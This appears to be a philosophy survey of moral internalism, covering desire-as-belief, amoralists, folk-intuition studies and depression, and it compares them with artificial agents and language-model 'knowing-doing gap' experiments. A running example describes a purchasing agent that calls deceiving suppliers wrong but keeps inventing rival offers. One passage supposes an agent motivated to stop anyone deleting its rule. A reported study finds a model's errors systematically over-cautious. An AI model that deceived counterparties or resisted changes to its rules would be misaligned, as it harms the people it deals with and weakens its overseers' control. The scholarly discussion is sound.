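The new information eliminates the "neither" row and spreads its probability evenly over the others. P(A°) rises to 2/3, but P(A° given A) stays at 1/2. Under Desire as Belief, the agent's desire for honest dealing is now 2/3 and must fall to 1/2 once the agent learns that it deals honestly, which violates invariance. The gap is wider if the agent instead learns that A and A° are not both true, because P(A°) then falls to 1/3 and P(A° given A) falls to 0. Hájek and Pettit add that it would not help to say that desire is only close to belief in goodness, or proportional to it, because the gaps can be large.

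Lewis concluded that we should keep the usual rules for updating beliefs and reject Desire as Belief.

### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a different equation, V(A) = P(A° given A). In the table, this probability is 1/2 before and after the update, and learning A cannot change it because it is already conditional on A. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis thought Price's equation was equivalent to V(A) = P(G given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational agents would then want the same ultimate good. Lewis did not try to refute this view, which he called "comparatively simple and unproblematic". He thought it was the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism, because he was looking for a kind that let equally rational and well-informed agents want different things.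 The view is still a large exception to his argument, because a moral rationalist might want to say that rational agents share an ultimate good. Campbell thinks Price could also avoid the conclusion that all rational agents want the same ultimate good by allowing G to differ from one agent to another.

Another problem for the simple equation is that it ignores degrees of goodness. Suppose one deal is certain to do a little good and another has a one-in-ten chance of saving a life. The probability that the outcome is good is 1 for the first deal and 0.1 for the second, but a sensible person may well want the second more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that rational desire should match expected goodness, which depends partly on how good each outcome would be. This is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it.

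Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it holds A° fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If "honest dealing is good" means roughly "I approve of honest dealing", the sentence can express a different proposition after the update, and its probability may still match the desire. The same is true if "right" means "best by the agent's own expectations". Lewis thought this reply was too easy. The reply also makes disagreement puzzling, because a manager who says that honesty is good and a colleague who says that it isn't would each be reporting their own attitude, and both could be correct. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they are similarly minded can treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. The manager and the purchasing agent would have much less reason to make that assumption.

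Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, trace Lewis's result to the kind of information he used, since "A or A°" mixes a claim about what happens with a claim about what is good. They construct cases in which an agent's beliefs about the facts are independent of its beliefs about value. In these cases, Desire as Belief and invariance are consistent as long as the agent learns only facts. Where facts and values are correlated, they see no reason to accept invariance. For example, an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting may prefer a standard of athleticism that favours jumpers, and change her mind on learning that she will sprint well. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), argue that invariance is inconsistent with the standard version of the decision theory that Lewis himself used. They also show that even without invariance,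 every version of Desire as Belief with only two levels of goodness fails.

So the simplest equation is probably false, though perhaps not for Lewis's reason, and some closely related equations remain tenable. The theorem also doesn't refute most of the anti-Humeans in this section. Nagel can say that a belief produces a desire without saying that the two are equally strong. McDowell's claim is about how a virtuous person sees a situation, not about how confident she is that something is good. The numerical argument also requires an agent that is unsure. If the purchasing agent is certain that honest dealing is good, P(A°) and P(A° given A) are both 1, and updating in the usual way can't make them differ. The table therefore doesn't count against an internalist who says only that anyone certain that an act is good has some desire to do it.

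### Where belief and desire would be in a machine

In one simple design for an artificial agent, the division is explicit. A world model gives the probability of each outcome o if the agent does a, and a utility function U gives each outcome a score. The agent does whatever maximises

Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

The world model functions as belief and the utility function as desire. An engineer could reverse the sign of every utility score without changing the world model, and the agent would then use the same knowledge to pursue the opposite ends. A world-model entry such as "deceiving suppliers is wrong" would affect the agent's choices only if the utility scores depended on it, directly or indirectly.

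Such an agent is Humean by design, so it shows that Humean agents are possible, but not that every agent must be one. McDowell could add that an entry in a world model is not the moral understanding he had in mind. (Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He claims that it does not need the Humean theory.) Some designs also have more than two parts. *Rationale behind the concept of goal* describes the belief-desire-intention architecture for software agents, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work and represents intentions as well as beliefs and desires.

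An engineer could also try to build an anti-Humean agent. Suppose she adds a rule that raises the score of an action a whenever the world model gives a high probability to "a is right". A Humean will say that the rule is just a desire to do what is right. An anti-Humean can compare it to a rule of inference. Someone who concludes "q" from "p" and "if p then q" does not need a further belief that the inference is valid. Similarly, an agent may not need a further desire to get from "this is right" to wanting to do it.

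We can tell these descriptions apart by the agent's motives. An agent that desires to do what is right has a motive to find out what is right and to stop anyone from deleting the rule, since the agent would do fewer right acts without it. An agent that merely follows the rule need not have either motive. If the agent acted as if it had neither, calling the rule a desire would stretch Smith's idea of a goal, because the agent would not be trying to bring anything about until the rule had operated.

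A trained neural network has no parts labelled as beliefs or desires, but Smith's causal test might help identify them. Researchers could look for internal states that change when the evidence changes, and for others that persist and steer behaviour until the world matches them. They might also find states that do both.

### Sparks on reinforcement learning

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks asks where a moral judgment could be in a system that learns by reinforcement. Such a system observes the state of its environment, acts, and learns to maximise a reward. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. According to the "reward hypothesis", any goal can be represented as the attempt to maximise some reward function. If that is true, and doing what is right is a goal, some reinforcement learner should be able to make moral judgments.

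Sparks rejects the reward function as a candidate for moral judgment because moral judgment requires "reflective distance", the ability to step back from any motive and ask whether acting on it would be good. An agent with a fixed reward function can't step back from the goal of maximising it. The reward function looks like a candidate because it combines two features that people find puzzling in moral judgment: it is in a sense objective, since the agent doesn't decide what it contains, and it shapes what the agent learns to do.

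The value function predicts how much reward will follow, given how the agent chooses actions. Sparks grants that it resembles both a belief and a desire. It is a fairly good model of a besire, because the agent revises its estimate when the predicted reward fails to arrive and uses the same estimate to choose what to do. But the estimate motivates the agent only because the agent selects actions with high values. If it selected actions with low values, the same estimates would lead it to avoid reward. A Humean can say that the selection rule supplies the missing desire. Sparks objects instead that a value function does not let an agent examine its motives and decide which of them to endorse.

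Sparks is also dissatisfied with training a system to predict human moral judgments. Such a system could not step back from its own motives, and it might preserve the moral opinions of one time and place. Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should be uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour seems more promising to him. But Russell allows that the machine might eventually become certain about what people want, and Sparks thinks it should still be able to question whether satisfying those preferences would be right. He considers agents that never become certain of their reward, but does not know what kind of uncertainty they would need or what would maintain it.

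Reflective distance is a demanding requirement. A child who judges that hitting her brother was wrong may never have asked whether her own motives are good, and many philosophers would still say she has made a moral judgment. So Sparks's argument shows at most that these two functions are not the kind of moral judgment he thinks a trustworthy general AI would need. He sees no reason to think machines could never make such judgments.

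Even reflective distance would not be enough for good behaviour. Suppose the purchasing agent could step back from the goal of low prices, ask whether pursuing it by deception was good, and answer no. Something would still have to connect that answer to what the agent does next. Sparks asks how reflection can affect the motives it examines, but does not claim to know. A Humean would say that reflection can affect them only if the agent already wants to act as it judges best.

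## Can someone sincerely judge an act wrong and not care at all?

Externalists say yes, and their main argument is that we can coherently imagine such a person, the amoralist. David Brink developed this argument in 1986 and 1989.

### The amoralist argument

In 1999 Sigrún Svavarsdóttir described a man called Patrick, who could help a victim of political persecution at almost no cost to himself. A woman who has taken risks to help such a victim tells him that he has a moral duty to do the same. Patrick agrees that he has this duty, says that he can't be bothered, and shows no regret afterwards. Since helping would cost him so little, it is hard to say that he has some moral motivation which a stronger motive outweighs. The argument is then short:

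1. If internalism is true, nobody could judge that he ought to help and have no motivation at all to do so.
2. We can coherently imagine Patrick judging that he ought to help and having no such motivation.
3. So internalism is false.

Since most internalists are making a claim about a concept, externalists can refute them with a coherent story about Patrick and don't need to find a real one. But the second premise requires a story in which Patrick judges that he ought to help, not just one in which he says so. A child may think she is imagining the largest prime number when she is only imagining a mathematician who announces it. Internalists can say that we similarly imagine Patrick agreeing aloud with a moral judgment and mistake this for imagining him making it. Because Patrick isn't depressed or confused, his case also threatens conditional internalism, unless his indifference itself makes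 him irrational or abnormal.

Svavarsdóttir argues that the burden of proof is on internalists. Björklund and colleagues report her reasoning that anyone who rules out a possible explanation has to show why. Patrick might be lying, might not understand what he is saying, or might have made the judgment and not care. Internalists rule out the last explanation, while externalists leave all three open. Svavarsdóttir's rule is sensible for choosing between coherent explanations, but an internalist thinks the last one is incoherent, just as "he's a bachelor, but his wife is away" is incoherent as an explanation of why a man is dining alone. The internalist needs to argue for this, but an externalist who needs the story about Patrick to be coherent also has to argue that it is.

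Svavarsdóttir also offers an explanation of why amoralists seem so strange if they are possible. People who make moral judgments usually have some commitment to morality, so we expect to find one. If we know some other reason why a person made the judgment, we should stop being puzzled. The purchasing agent is a good test of this because we know it called deception wrong in answer to its manager's question. Its indifference does seem less strange for that reason. But the question would also explain the agent's answer if it had made no judgment at all, so we can stop being puzzled without having imagined a moral judgment that leaves the agent unmoved.

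### Inverted commas

R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) gives internalists a way to explain people like Patrick. Hare pointed out that someone can use a moral word as if it were in inverted commas, so that "I ought to help" means roughly that people's accepted standards require helping. A person can report those standards without accepting them, as an atheist can tell a visitor which foods a religion forbids. On this reading, the purchasing agent told the manager that people call deception wrong, which is true but gives the agent no motive to be honest.

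Externalists answer that an amoralist can reject the accepted standards. Suppose everyone in the purchasing agent's industry thinks it fair to invent rival offers. The agent says this is wrong, explains that everyone has overlooked the harm to small suppliers, and keeps inventing them. It can't be reporting what people in the industry call wrong, though it might be reporting the standards of outsiders. To rule that out, suppose also that nobody anywhere had condemned the practice before and that the agent's argument later convinces everybody. The agent would then have been right where everyone else was wrong, and it would have had no existing opinion to report.

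This seems to refute the simplest form of Hare's reply, but some internalists don't need it. *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect* (Shields, 2016) quotes a case from James Dreier about a politician who tells his individualist friends that they are mistaken and that a life in the service of others is really good. The politician has no inclination to serve anyone and promotes self-reliance whenever he can. Dreier still denies that he has the belief, and says he is using "good" either insincerely or incorrectly. According to Björklund and colleagues, critics such as Svavarsdóttir and Adina Roskies find internalist replies to the amoralist ad hoc. The complaint has some force here, since the only sign that the politician misuses the word is that he is unmoved.

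### Smith's colour analogy

Michael Smith offered some independent support for the reply in *The Moral Problem*. Suppose a woman has been blind from birth but has always had a machine that lets her feel on her skin how surfaces reflect light. She calls ripe tomatoes red and grass green at least as reliably as sighted people do. She can also correct a sighted person who misjudges a colour in bad light, so she isn't just repeating other people's opinions. Many people would still deny that she has fully mastered colour words, since she has never seen a colour. Smith suggests that amoralists may be in the same position. They may apply "wrong" to the right acts and even correct other people's mistakes, but if being motivated is part of mastering the word, they are trying to make moral judgments and failing.

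The agent that disagrees with its whole industry is therefore no problem for Smith. Externalists object instead that he assumes what he should prove. His analogy with color helps internalists only if motivation is as important to the concept of wrongness as visual experience is to the concept of red, and externalists deny this. They could compare the amoralist to a doctor who diagnoses diseases accurately but doesn't care whether her patients recover. Nobody would say she lacks the concept of disease. We can't tell which comparison to trust unless we already know whether "wrong" is more like "red" or more like "diseased". Smith has another argument against externalism that doesn't depend on our reactions to amoralists. It concerns what good people want, and belongs with the question of whether to aim at what is right as such.

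According to Millar's *Making Moral Judgements* (2005), people who make moral judgments hold themselves and others to account, which they can do only if they are generally susceptible to attitudes such as resentment and guilt. An amoralist might lack this susceptibility, but someone who has it can judge sincerely even when a particular judgment fails to move her. One could look for something similar in the purchasing agent by checking whether it treats a supplier's lie differently from an honest mistake that costs the same. But Millar is describing the act of making a judgment, and grants that a person could have a moral belief without motivation. In this debate a moral judgment is a state of mind, so an externalist cognitivist could accept most of Millar's account and say that the belief is the judgment.

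### Missionaries and Moral Twin Earth

Another argument for a link between moral judgment and motivation starts from how whole communities use moral words. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and learns that their most general word of commendation is also "good". He applies it to meek and gentle people, while they apply it to bold people who collect a lot of scalps. The two sides seem to disagree about what sort of person to admire, but if "good" just meant the qualities each side had in mind, they would be talking about different things. Hare concluded that the two words have the same evaluative meaning because both sides use them to commend.

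Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built a more elaborate case in the early 1990s. They argued against a kind of moral realism on which "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of it, much as "water" refers to H₂O. On a planet they call Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" as we do to deliberate, criticise each other and decide what to do. But suppose our use of the word tracks which acts have the best consequences, while theirs tracks which acts conform to certain duties, whatever the consequences. We say it is right to break a promise in order to save more lives, and they say it isn't. If each word meant what it tracks, both statements could be true and we wouldn't be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think it much more natural to say that we do disagree. If so, the words share a meaning despite tracking different properties, and they have their practical role in common.

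In both cases, the practical role of "wrong" stays the same while the property it tracks varies, which suggests that a shared role is enough for a shared meaning. The amoralist is the reverse case, because his word tracks the same property as ours but has no practical role in his life. To conclude that he doesn't mean "wrong" by it, we would need a further argument that each speaker needs the role to share the meaning.

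Both cases also concern the role a word has in a community. Patrick speaks the same language as the woman who appeals to him, so his word may get its meaning from how other people use it. A man who can't tell elms from beeches still means elms when he says "elm", because other speakers can tell them apart. The cases therefore support community-level internalism better than strong internalism, and they leave open the possibility that the purchasing agent's words get their meaning from the people whose language it uses.

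### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the usual candidates for real amoralists. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* gives the example of the murderer Ted Bundy, arguing that such crimes seem monstrous partly because the criminal knows they are wrong and isn't deterred at all. The evidence about what psychopaths know is mixed. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths in secure hospitals did not distinguish, as other patients did, between moral wrongs such as hitting someone and breaches of convention such as talking in class. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so that they couldn't simply condemn all of them, and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Even perfect sorting would not settle whether psychopaths really make moral judgments, since Smith's blind woman sorts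 colours perfectly and it is still disputed whether she really makes colour judgments.

Shaun Nichols (2002) asked instead what ordinary people think about psychopaths. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When asked, 85% of the students said John really understands that hurting others is wrong. Nichols took this to count against Smith's version of internalism.

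The result did not replicate when Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the study word for word in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*. Of 93 people recruited online, 48% said yes, as did 50% of 40 American college students. They also found faults in the design. John has no emotional reaction to hurting people, but he might still have some slight motivation not to do it, and the story does not make clear that he is rational in Smith's sense. Participants may also have credited John with whatever blame requires because they wanted to blame a killer.

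### Anna and the famine

Strandberg and Björklund gave 176 participants, nearly all of them students, a series of stories about a woman called Anna. She watches a television programme about a famine and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. They asked whether she could think she is morally required to give. In the basic story, 76% said yes. When told that Anna was mentally healthy, 79% did.

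The second figure is a problem for conditional internalists, who allow a depressed Anna to be unmoved by her judgment, but not a healthy one. If ordinary speakers shared their concept, far more should have answered yes for the depressed Anna than for the healthy one, but the figure for the depressed Anna was also 79%. A follow-up with 101 students described a society that sorts acts into right and wrong much as we do, but in which nobody is ever motivated to do what they classify as required. Of these students, 81% said that its citizens could think they were morally required to do these things, which is awkward for community-level internalists.

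The exception was a version in which Anna was a psychopath, where only 42% said yes. Participants who had studied some philosophy split almost evenly, while those who had studied none said no by 58 to 31. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that the second group said no because they thought psychopaths can't empathise and so can't make moral judgments, not because Anna lacked motivation. If so, people might for the same reason deny that a machine makes moral judgments, even if it reliably acted on what it said.

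However, Björnsson and colleagues point out that "Could it be the case" can mean "is it compatible with what we know?" Someone who reads it this way might say no because the judgment seems unlikely, or yes because nothing in the story rules it out, without having any view about what the concept of moral judgment allows.

### Anna and the two phones

Björnsson and colleagues, who include Strandberg and Björklund, therefore asked whether Anna does make the judgment. Their story resembles the purchasing agent's choice between two equally priced deals. Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, and $20 goes to starving children if she takes the left one. She classifies not taking the left phone as "morally wrong" but doesn't have "even the slightest impulse" to take it. In the main version, she lacks compassion and empathy. In others, she uses "wrong" only for what most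 people call wrong, has lost interest in everything after a personal crisis, or is unmoved for no stated reason. In a control version, the phones differ in colour, and she struggles with her conscience before taking the one she prefers. Each participant answered one question, about whether Anna understands, whether she believes, or whether she herself thinks that not choosing the charitable phone is wrong.

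| Anna | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks empathy | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| Reports what others call wrong | 51% | 45% | 20% |
| Is listless after a crisis | 81% | 70% | not asked |
| Is unmoved for no stated reason | 55% | 36% | not asked |
| Struggles, then gives in | 85% | 80% | not asked |

Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people have an internalist conception of moral belief. When Anna had some motivation, 80% credited her with the belief, compared with 36% when she had none and the story gave no reason. But between 33 and 88 people answered each question, and only 36 answered the one where the story gave no reason. Their answers were not statistically significantly different from those about the Anna without empathy, for whom the figures of 46% and 49% are close to an even split.

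They also think the answers give Hare some support. Participants were as willing to attribute the belief to the Anna who merely reports convention as to the Anna without empathy. So when people say that someone "believes" an act is wrong, they may not mean that she has made a moral judgment of her own. But the last column counts against Hare. Nearly half said that the Anna without empathy herself thinks the choice is wrong, compared with 20% for the Anna who reports convention. Many participants therefore seem to distinguish an amoralist from someone who uses moral words in inverted commas, as externalists say we should.

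### Later studies

Hare's account could explain the gap between "understands" and "believes" if participants meant only that Anna understands what other people condemn. Shields tested this with acts that people disagree about, smoking marijuana for fun and having an abortion to avoid becoming a parent. In the abortion story, Jane agrees with a friend that ending her pregnancy for this reason is wrong, adds that she doesn't care at all, and goes ahead. Because someone can understand that an act is wrong only if it is wrong, Shields kept only the 77 of 400 participants who thought the act wrong themselves. They were still more willing to say that the character understood this than that she believed it, although there was no general opinion for her to report. In another study, 139 people read that a character either believed or understood that what she was doing was wrong. They expected slightly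 more guilt from the one who believed it, so people may take "believes" to imply some emotional commitment.

*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* explains this ambiguity by distinguishing thin from thick belief. A thin belief is just information that a person stores as true, while a thick belief also involves something like endorsement or emotion. One experiment described Michael, a once honest worker who has lost all motivation to be honest and lies about his overtime. Only 17% of participants said that he believes he ought to tell the truth, but 76% said that "at least on some level" he thinks so. A case about a copy editor who has stopped caring about comma splices produced a similar but smaller gap, 65% against 87%. The paper concludes that internalists are right about thick belief, externalists are right about thin belief, and morality has no special connection with motivation.

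This is a neat solution, but the phrase "at least on some level" may simply make it easier to say yes. To test this, the experimenters described a politician who had never supported help for the poor, and only 6% of participants said that on some level he thinks he ought to help them. But he had never shown any sign of thinking so, and the phrase might still make participants more likely to say yes about someone who had. In the phone study, changing "believes" to "herself thinks" made almost no difference for the Anna without empathy. Apart from this politician, the unmotivated characters in the experiments on thick and thin belief had all cared once. Some internalists already allow that a person can keep a moral judgment after losing the motivation, but the purchasing agent may never have had any motivation.

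### What surveys can show about a concept

Hopster argues in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* that current experiments on whether people think morality is objective don't directly address the traditional metaethical questions. That seems right, since most people could be wrong about whether morality is objective. Surveys are more relevant to internalism as a claim about a concept, because how competent speakers apply a concept is evidence about what it includes. They also provide a check on philosophers, who may see what their theories lead them to expect.

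These answers are still weak evidence. Internalists say that moral judgment without motivation is impossible, but participants were asked "Does Anna believe it?", which isn't a question about what is possible. Someone might answer no because people who don't care usually don't mean what they say, and an externalist can accept that. The phone story reduces this problem by stressing that Anna classifies acts as the rest of us do, but probably doesn't remove it. People also misapply concepts they have, so a majority can be mistaken. When answers split as evenly as some of these did, the participants may not share a single concept. Björklund and colleagues report a similar suggestion about philosophers, that internalists and externalists may each be describing their own concept correctly.

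Björnsson and colleagues add that how moral thinking works may matter most for metaethics, and that it has to be studied directly, for instance in patients with brain damage. How the thinking works also matters more for the manager than whether the word "believes" applies. Participants who read the same story, in which Anna doesn't care which phone she gets, disagreed about whether she believes her choice is wrong.

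## What do depression, apathy and weakness of will show, and do machines have anything like them?

Patrick is a healthy man who doesn't care about morality. Other people seem to care, or once did, and still fail to act on their moral judgments. Different things go wrong in these cases, though philosophers often mention them together. Suppose Ruth judges that she ought to visit a friend in hospital, but stays at home.

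A person who thinks she ought to visit a sick friend but stays home may be weak-willed. She wants to go and feels guilty about staying, but she wants to finish a film more. Or she may be depressed. She agrees that she ought to go but feels no motivation to, even though there is nothing else she would rather do, and she has also stopped cooking and opening her post. Or she may have a brain injury that leaves her able to discuss moral questions as well as anyone but unmoved by her friend's illness.

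### Motivation that loses and motivation that is missing

Weakness of will is no problem for strong internalism, because the weak-willed Ruth still has some motivation to go. Her case counts only against more ambitious claims, such as Plato's, as Mackie reads him, and perhaps Gibbard's, though Gibbard could answer that Ruth is not "of one mind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both weakness of will and depression as things that can defeat moral motivation. This blurs the difference between them, because Ruth still has the motive if she is torn.

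Depression does threaten strong internalism, because the depressed Ruth seems to have no motivation to go at all. Björklund and colleagues trace this objection to Michael Stocker (1979), Alfred Mele (1996), who writes of "listlessness", and several others. Depression does not threaten conditional internalism, since philosophers added the conditions largely to allow for people like her. Deferred internalism can also allow for her case if her moral judgments used to motivate her.

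A strong internalist can reply that depression masks Ruth's motivation without removing it. To test this, suppose a relative offers to drive her either to the hospital or the same distance in the opposite direction, and asks which she prefers. If she picks the hospital, she has some motivation to visit, and her illness only stops it from getting her out of the house. If she really has no preference, the reply looks implausible.

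Ruth may also have stopped making the judgment. Depressed people often think that nothing they do is any use, and if Ruth has come to believe that her visits do her friend no good, she may no longer think she ought to go, even if she still says she should. We could check this by asking for her reasons. If she gives the same ones as before, and corrects a nurse who tells her the friend won't mind her absence, she has probably kept the judgment.

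Björklund and colleagues report another reply from Michael Cholbi (2011), who argues that people with depression do not show the complete lack of moral motivation that the objection needs. An externalist can instead imagine a form of depression that does remove all moral motivation, but then the argument depends on what we can coherently imagine, as the argument from Patrick did, and real depression no longer supports it.

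People who lose their motivation without being depressed or apathetic are harder for conditional internalists to explain, though deferred internalism allows for them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman who has helped the sick and poor for twenty years decides she has done enough, yet still judges that she ought to help. But someone who thinks she has done enough may also think it is now somebody else's turn, in which case her judgment has changed along with her motivation.

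### Can "rational" mean more than "moved by one's judgments"?

Michael Smith would say that Ruth, who is depressed, is not fully rational. Adina Roskies objected in 2003 that his thesis is trivial if being practically rational just means desiring to act as one judges best. She added that it would apply equally to judgments that have nothing to do with morality.

To answer her, we need a definition of "rational" that doesn't mention being moved by one's moral judgments. One candidate is instrumental rationality, or skill at finding means to one's ends. This definition makes the thesis informative but probably false, because Ruth may know exactly which bus goes to the hospital, and an agent can be excellent at finding means without having every end it judges that it morally should have.

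Smith's own account does better because it lets us call Ruth's state irrational without first assuming that moral judgments must motivate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, to judge an act right is to believe that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Ruth therefore believes that a fully rational version of herself would want her to go, but she has no desire to go. Her attitudes don't match, like those of someone who believes that the evidence shows the bus leaves at six but doesn't believe that it leaves at six.

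So the thesis need not be trivial, but it now depends on a disputed claim about what moral judgments are about. Someone who thinks that "wrong" means "harmful" or "forbidden by God" can judge an act wrong without believing anything about what her rational self would want, so she shows no such mismatch if she is unmoved. Smith also has to explain "fully rational" without building moral motivation into the definition.

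Roskies's objection that the requirement isn't specific to morality seems less serious. Ruth also thinks she ought to eat properly, but doesn't. A requirement that covers both this judgment and her moral one explains why depression affects both.

### Roskies's patients

Roskies argued that any internalism strong enough to be interesting is false, citing real patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators studied such damage at length, and the best-known example is Phineas Gage. These patients do well on intelligence tests, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy they typically score highly on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning. But they often behave badly, and the electrical conductance of their skin does not change as it usually would when they see emotionally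 charged material. Roskies took the absence of this response as evidence that motivation was absent too.

If she is right, strong internalism has actual counterexamples. Internalists who require psychological normality can accept these cases, since the patients have brain damage. Those who require rationality may have more difficulty if the patients reason as well as the tests suggest.

Critics dispute both that these patients make moral judgments and that they lack moral motivation. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggest that the patients may lack moral concepts, may be making inverted-commas judgments, or may be motivated after all. Cholbi doubts that they have moral beliefs. Philip Gerrans and Kennett argue that moral judgment requires agency, which is impaired in these patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers think the patients have trouble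 in life generally, which sometimes shows up in moral situations, rather than a specifically moral deficit. People injured early in life can become violent, while those injured as adults do not, and it is unclear whether moral judgment or habit restrains the adults.

The skin test is weaker evidence than Roskies needs. It detects emotional arousal, but motivation need not be felt. A patient could reliably prefer an honest deal to a dishonest one at the same price without any change in his skin. Bad behaviour doesn't show that motivation is missing either, because other motives may have outweighed it. A better test would offer patients choices between options that differ only morally. Roskies wrote in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive because nobody had yet run the best-designed tests.

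### A machine that reasons to one option and picks another

An artificial agent would come closest to weakness of will if it worked out which option was better and then took a different one. AI researchers have measured something like this, which they call the "knowing-doing gap", in tasks that don't involve morality.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's language model Gemma2 27B a set of coloured buttons. Each button gave a random reward around its own unknown average, and the model had to collect as much reward as it could in 50 presses. A standard method, the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often the button is pressed. Untried buttons get an infinite score, and the player presses the button with the highest score. The researchers told the model to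 write down this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them, and repeated the test in 64 games.

They counted 87% of the model's calculations as correct, meaning that the right button came out on top. Yet even after a correct calculation, they report, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. (The figures vary slightly within the paper, whose introduction gives 64% for these "greedy" choices and whose appendix gives 89% for correct calculations.)

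*STOCKTAKE* (2026) objects to studies that compare an agent with a player who has information the agent lacks, because such comparisons can't distinguish ignorance from a failure to act on knowledge. That objection doesn't apply here, since the scores depend only on presses the model has seen. But a sample response shows a different problem. The model scored green at about 1.47 and blue at about 1.17, and noted that the untried buttons had infinite scores, but then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it.

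In this example, the model drew the wrong conclusion and then acted on it. Weak-willed Ruth, by contrast, concludes that she ought to go to the hospital but stays at home. The model is more like a shopper who reads three price tags correctly, concludes that the second-cheapest coat is the cheapest, and buys it. When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm, which suggests that it had trouble with untried options but could otherwise choose sensibly.

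*PaperGuide* (2026) used a three-button version of the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned correctly at only 13.7% of steps, and at those steps it chose the right button 41.6% of the time. A version fine-tuned to read research papers reached 50.3%. Random choice would be right about 33% of the time, so the smaller model's correct reasoning was only weakly related to its choices.

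Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied language models playing poker against each other to find where they go wrong between reasoning and acting. Wang checked separately whether each model's decision followed from its reasoning and whether its move matched its decision. The table gives the share of moves that contradicted the model's stated decision.

| Model | Decision taken from free text | Decision stated on its own line |
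|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few cases | 1.4% |

The high figures come from a program that searched the text for phrases like "best to call" and often picked up a move the model had considered and rejected. When the models had to state their decision on a separate line, they nearly always carried it out.

Their reasoning was less reliable. In about a third of the 653 mistakes by Claude Haiku 4.5 that Wang could classify, the model stated a rule correctly and then broke it. In one, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised, but it made the more cautious move of calling because its hand had only "marginal strength". Of these mistakes, 99.5% were too cautious, whereas a model that was simply bad at comparing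 numbers should have been too bold about as often. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these mistakes from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%. Only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's mistakes were of this kind.

This is the closest these experiments come to temptation, since a steady bias towards caution competes with the rule. But the bias changes the model's conclusion, and the model then acts on that conclusion. In a person, we would call that rationalisation rather than weakness of will, in which someone acts against a conclusion they still hold.

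A close match between conclusion and move doesn't prove that the conclusion caused the move, either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had another model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning to force a choice, and found that its preferred move had usually settled about halfway through. Where the text announced a decision, the preference had typically settled some 500 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) earlier, so the announcement may have reported a choice the model had already made. But text inserted into the reasoning did affect its choices. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that its second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to that move in 62.5% of cases even where it had been at least 95% set on another, and more often where it was less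 sure. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the model lost by not making the best move given its own beliefs and preferences. On a scale set by those estimated preferences, the loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. It would be rash to call this loss weakness of will, because some of it may be estimation error. They inferred the preferences from the model's moves, and with four moves to choose from, the estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. The method would also count a temptation as a preference if an agent gave in to it every time.

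In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction in a separate run. It may not have used the information about the wall when it chose, so these cases resemble acting against one's better judgment but may not be examples of it. The researchers caution that they use words like "belief" and "preference" only as labels for what they measured.

Weak-willed people can also do what they judge best, while these models often can't. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models proposed experiments and mentioned exploring new options in 92% of their reasoning traces, but on two of three measures their stated intention to explore was unrelated to how much they explored. When they had a tool that estimated uncertainty, the relation became positive on all three. The study calls this an "intention-ability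 gap". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it, a problem one can avoid by having another program run the algorithm. Help with computation works in both cases, but it wouldn't help a person overcome temptation.

More reasoning also seems to help models act on their judgments in some tasks, whereas people who think longer about a temptation do not reliably resist it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call an outside tool when a task requires one. It measured how much more often a model judged correctly but acted wrongly than judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first.

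### A machine that answers moral questions and does nothing about them

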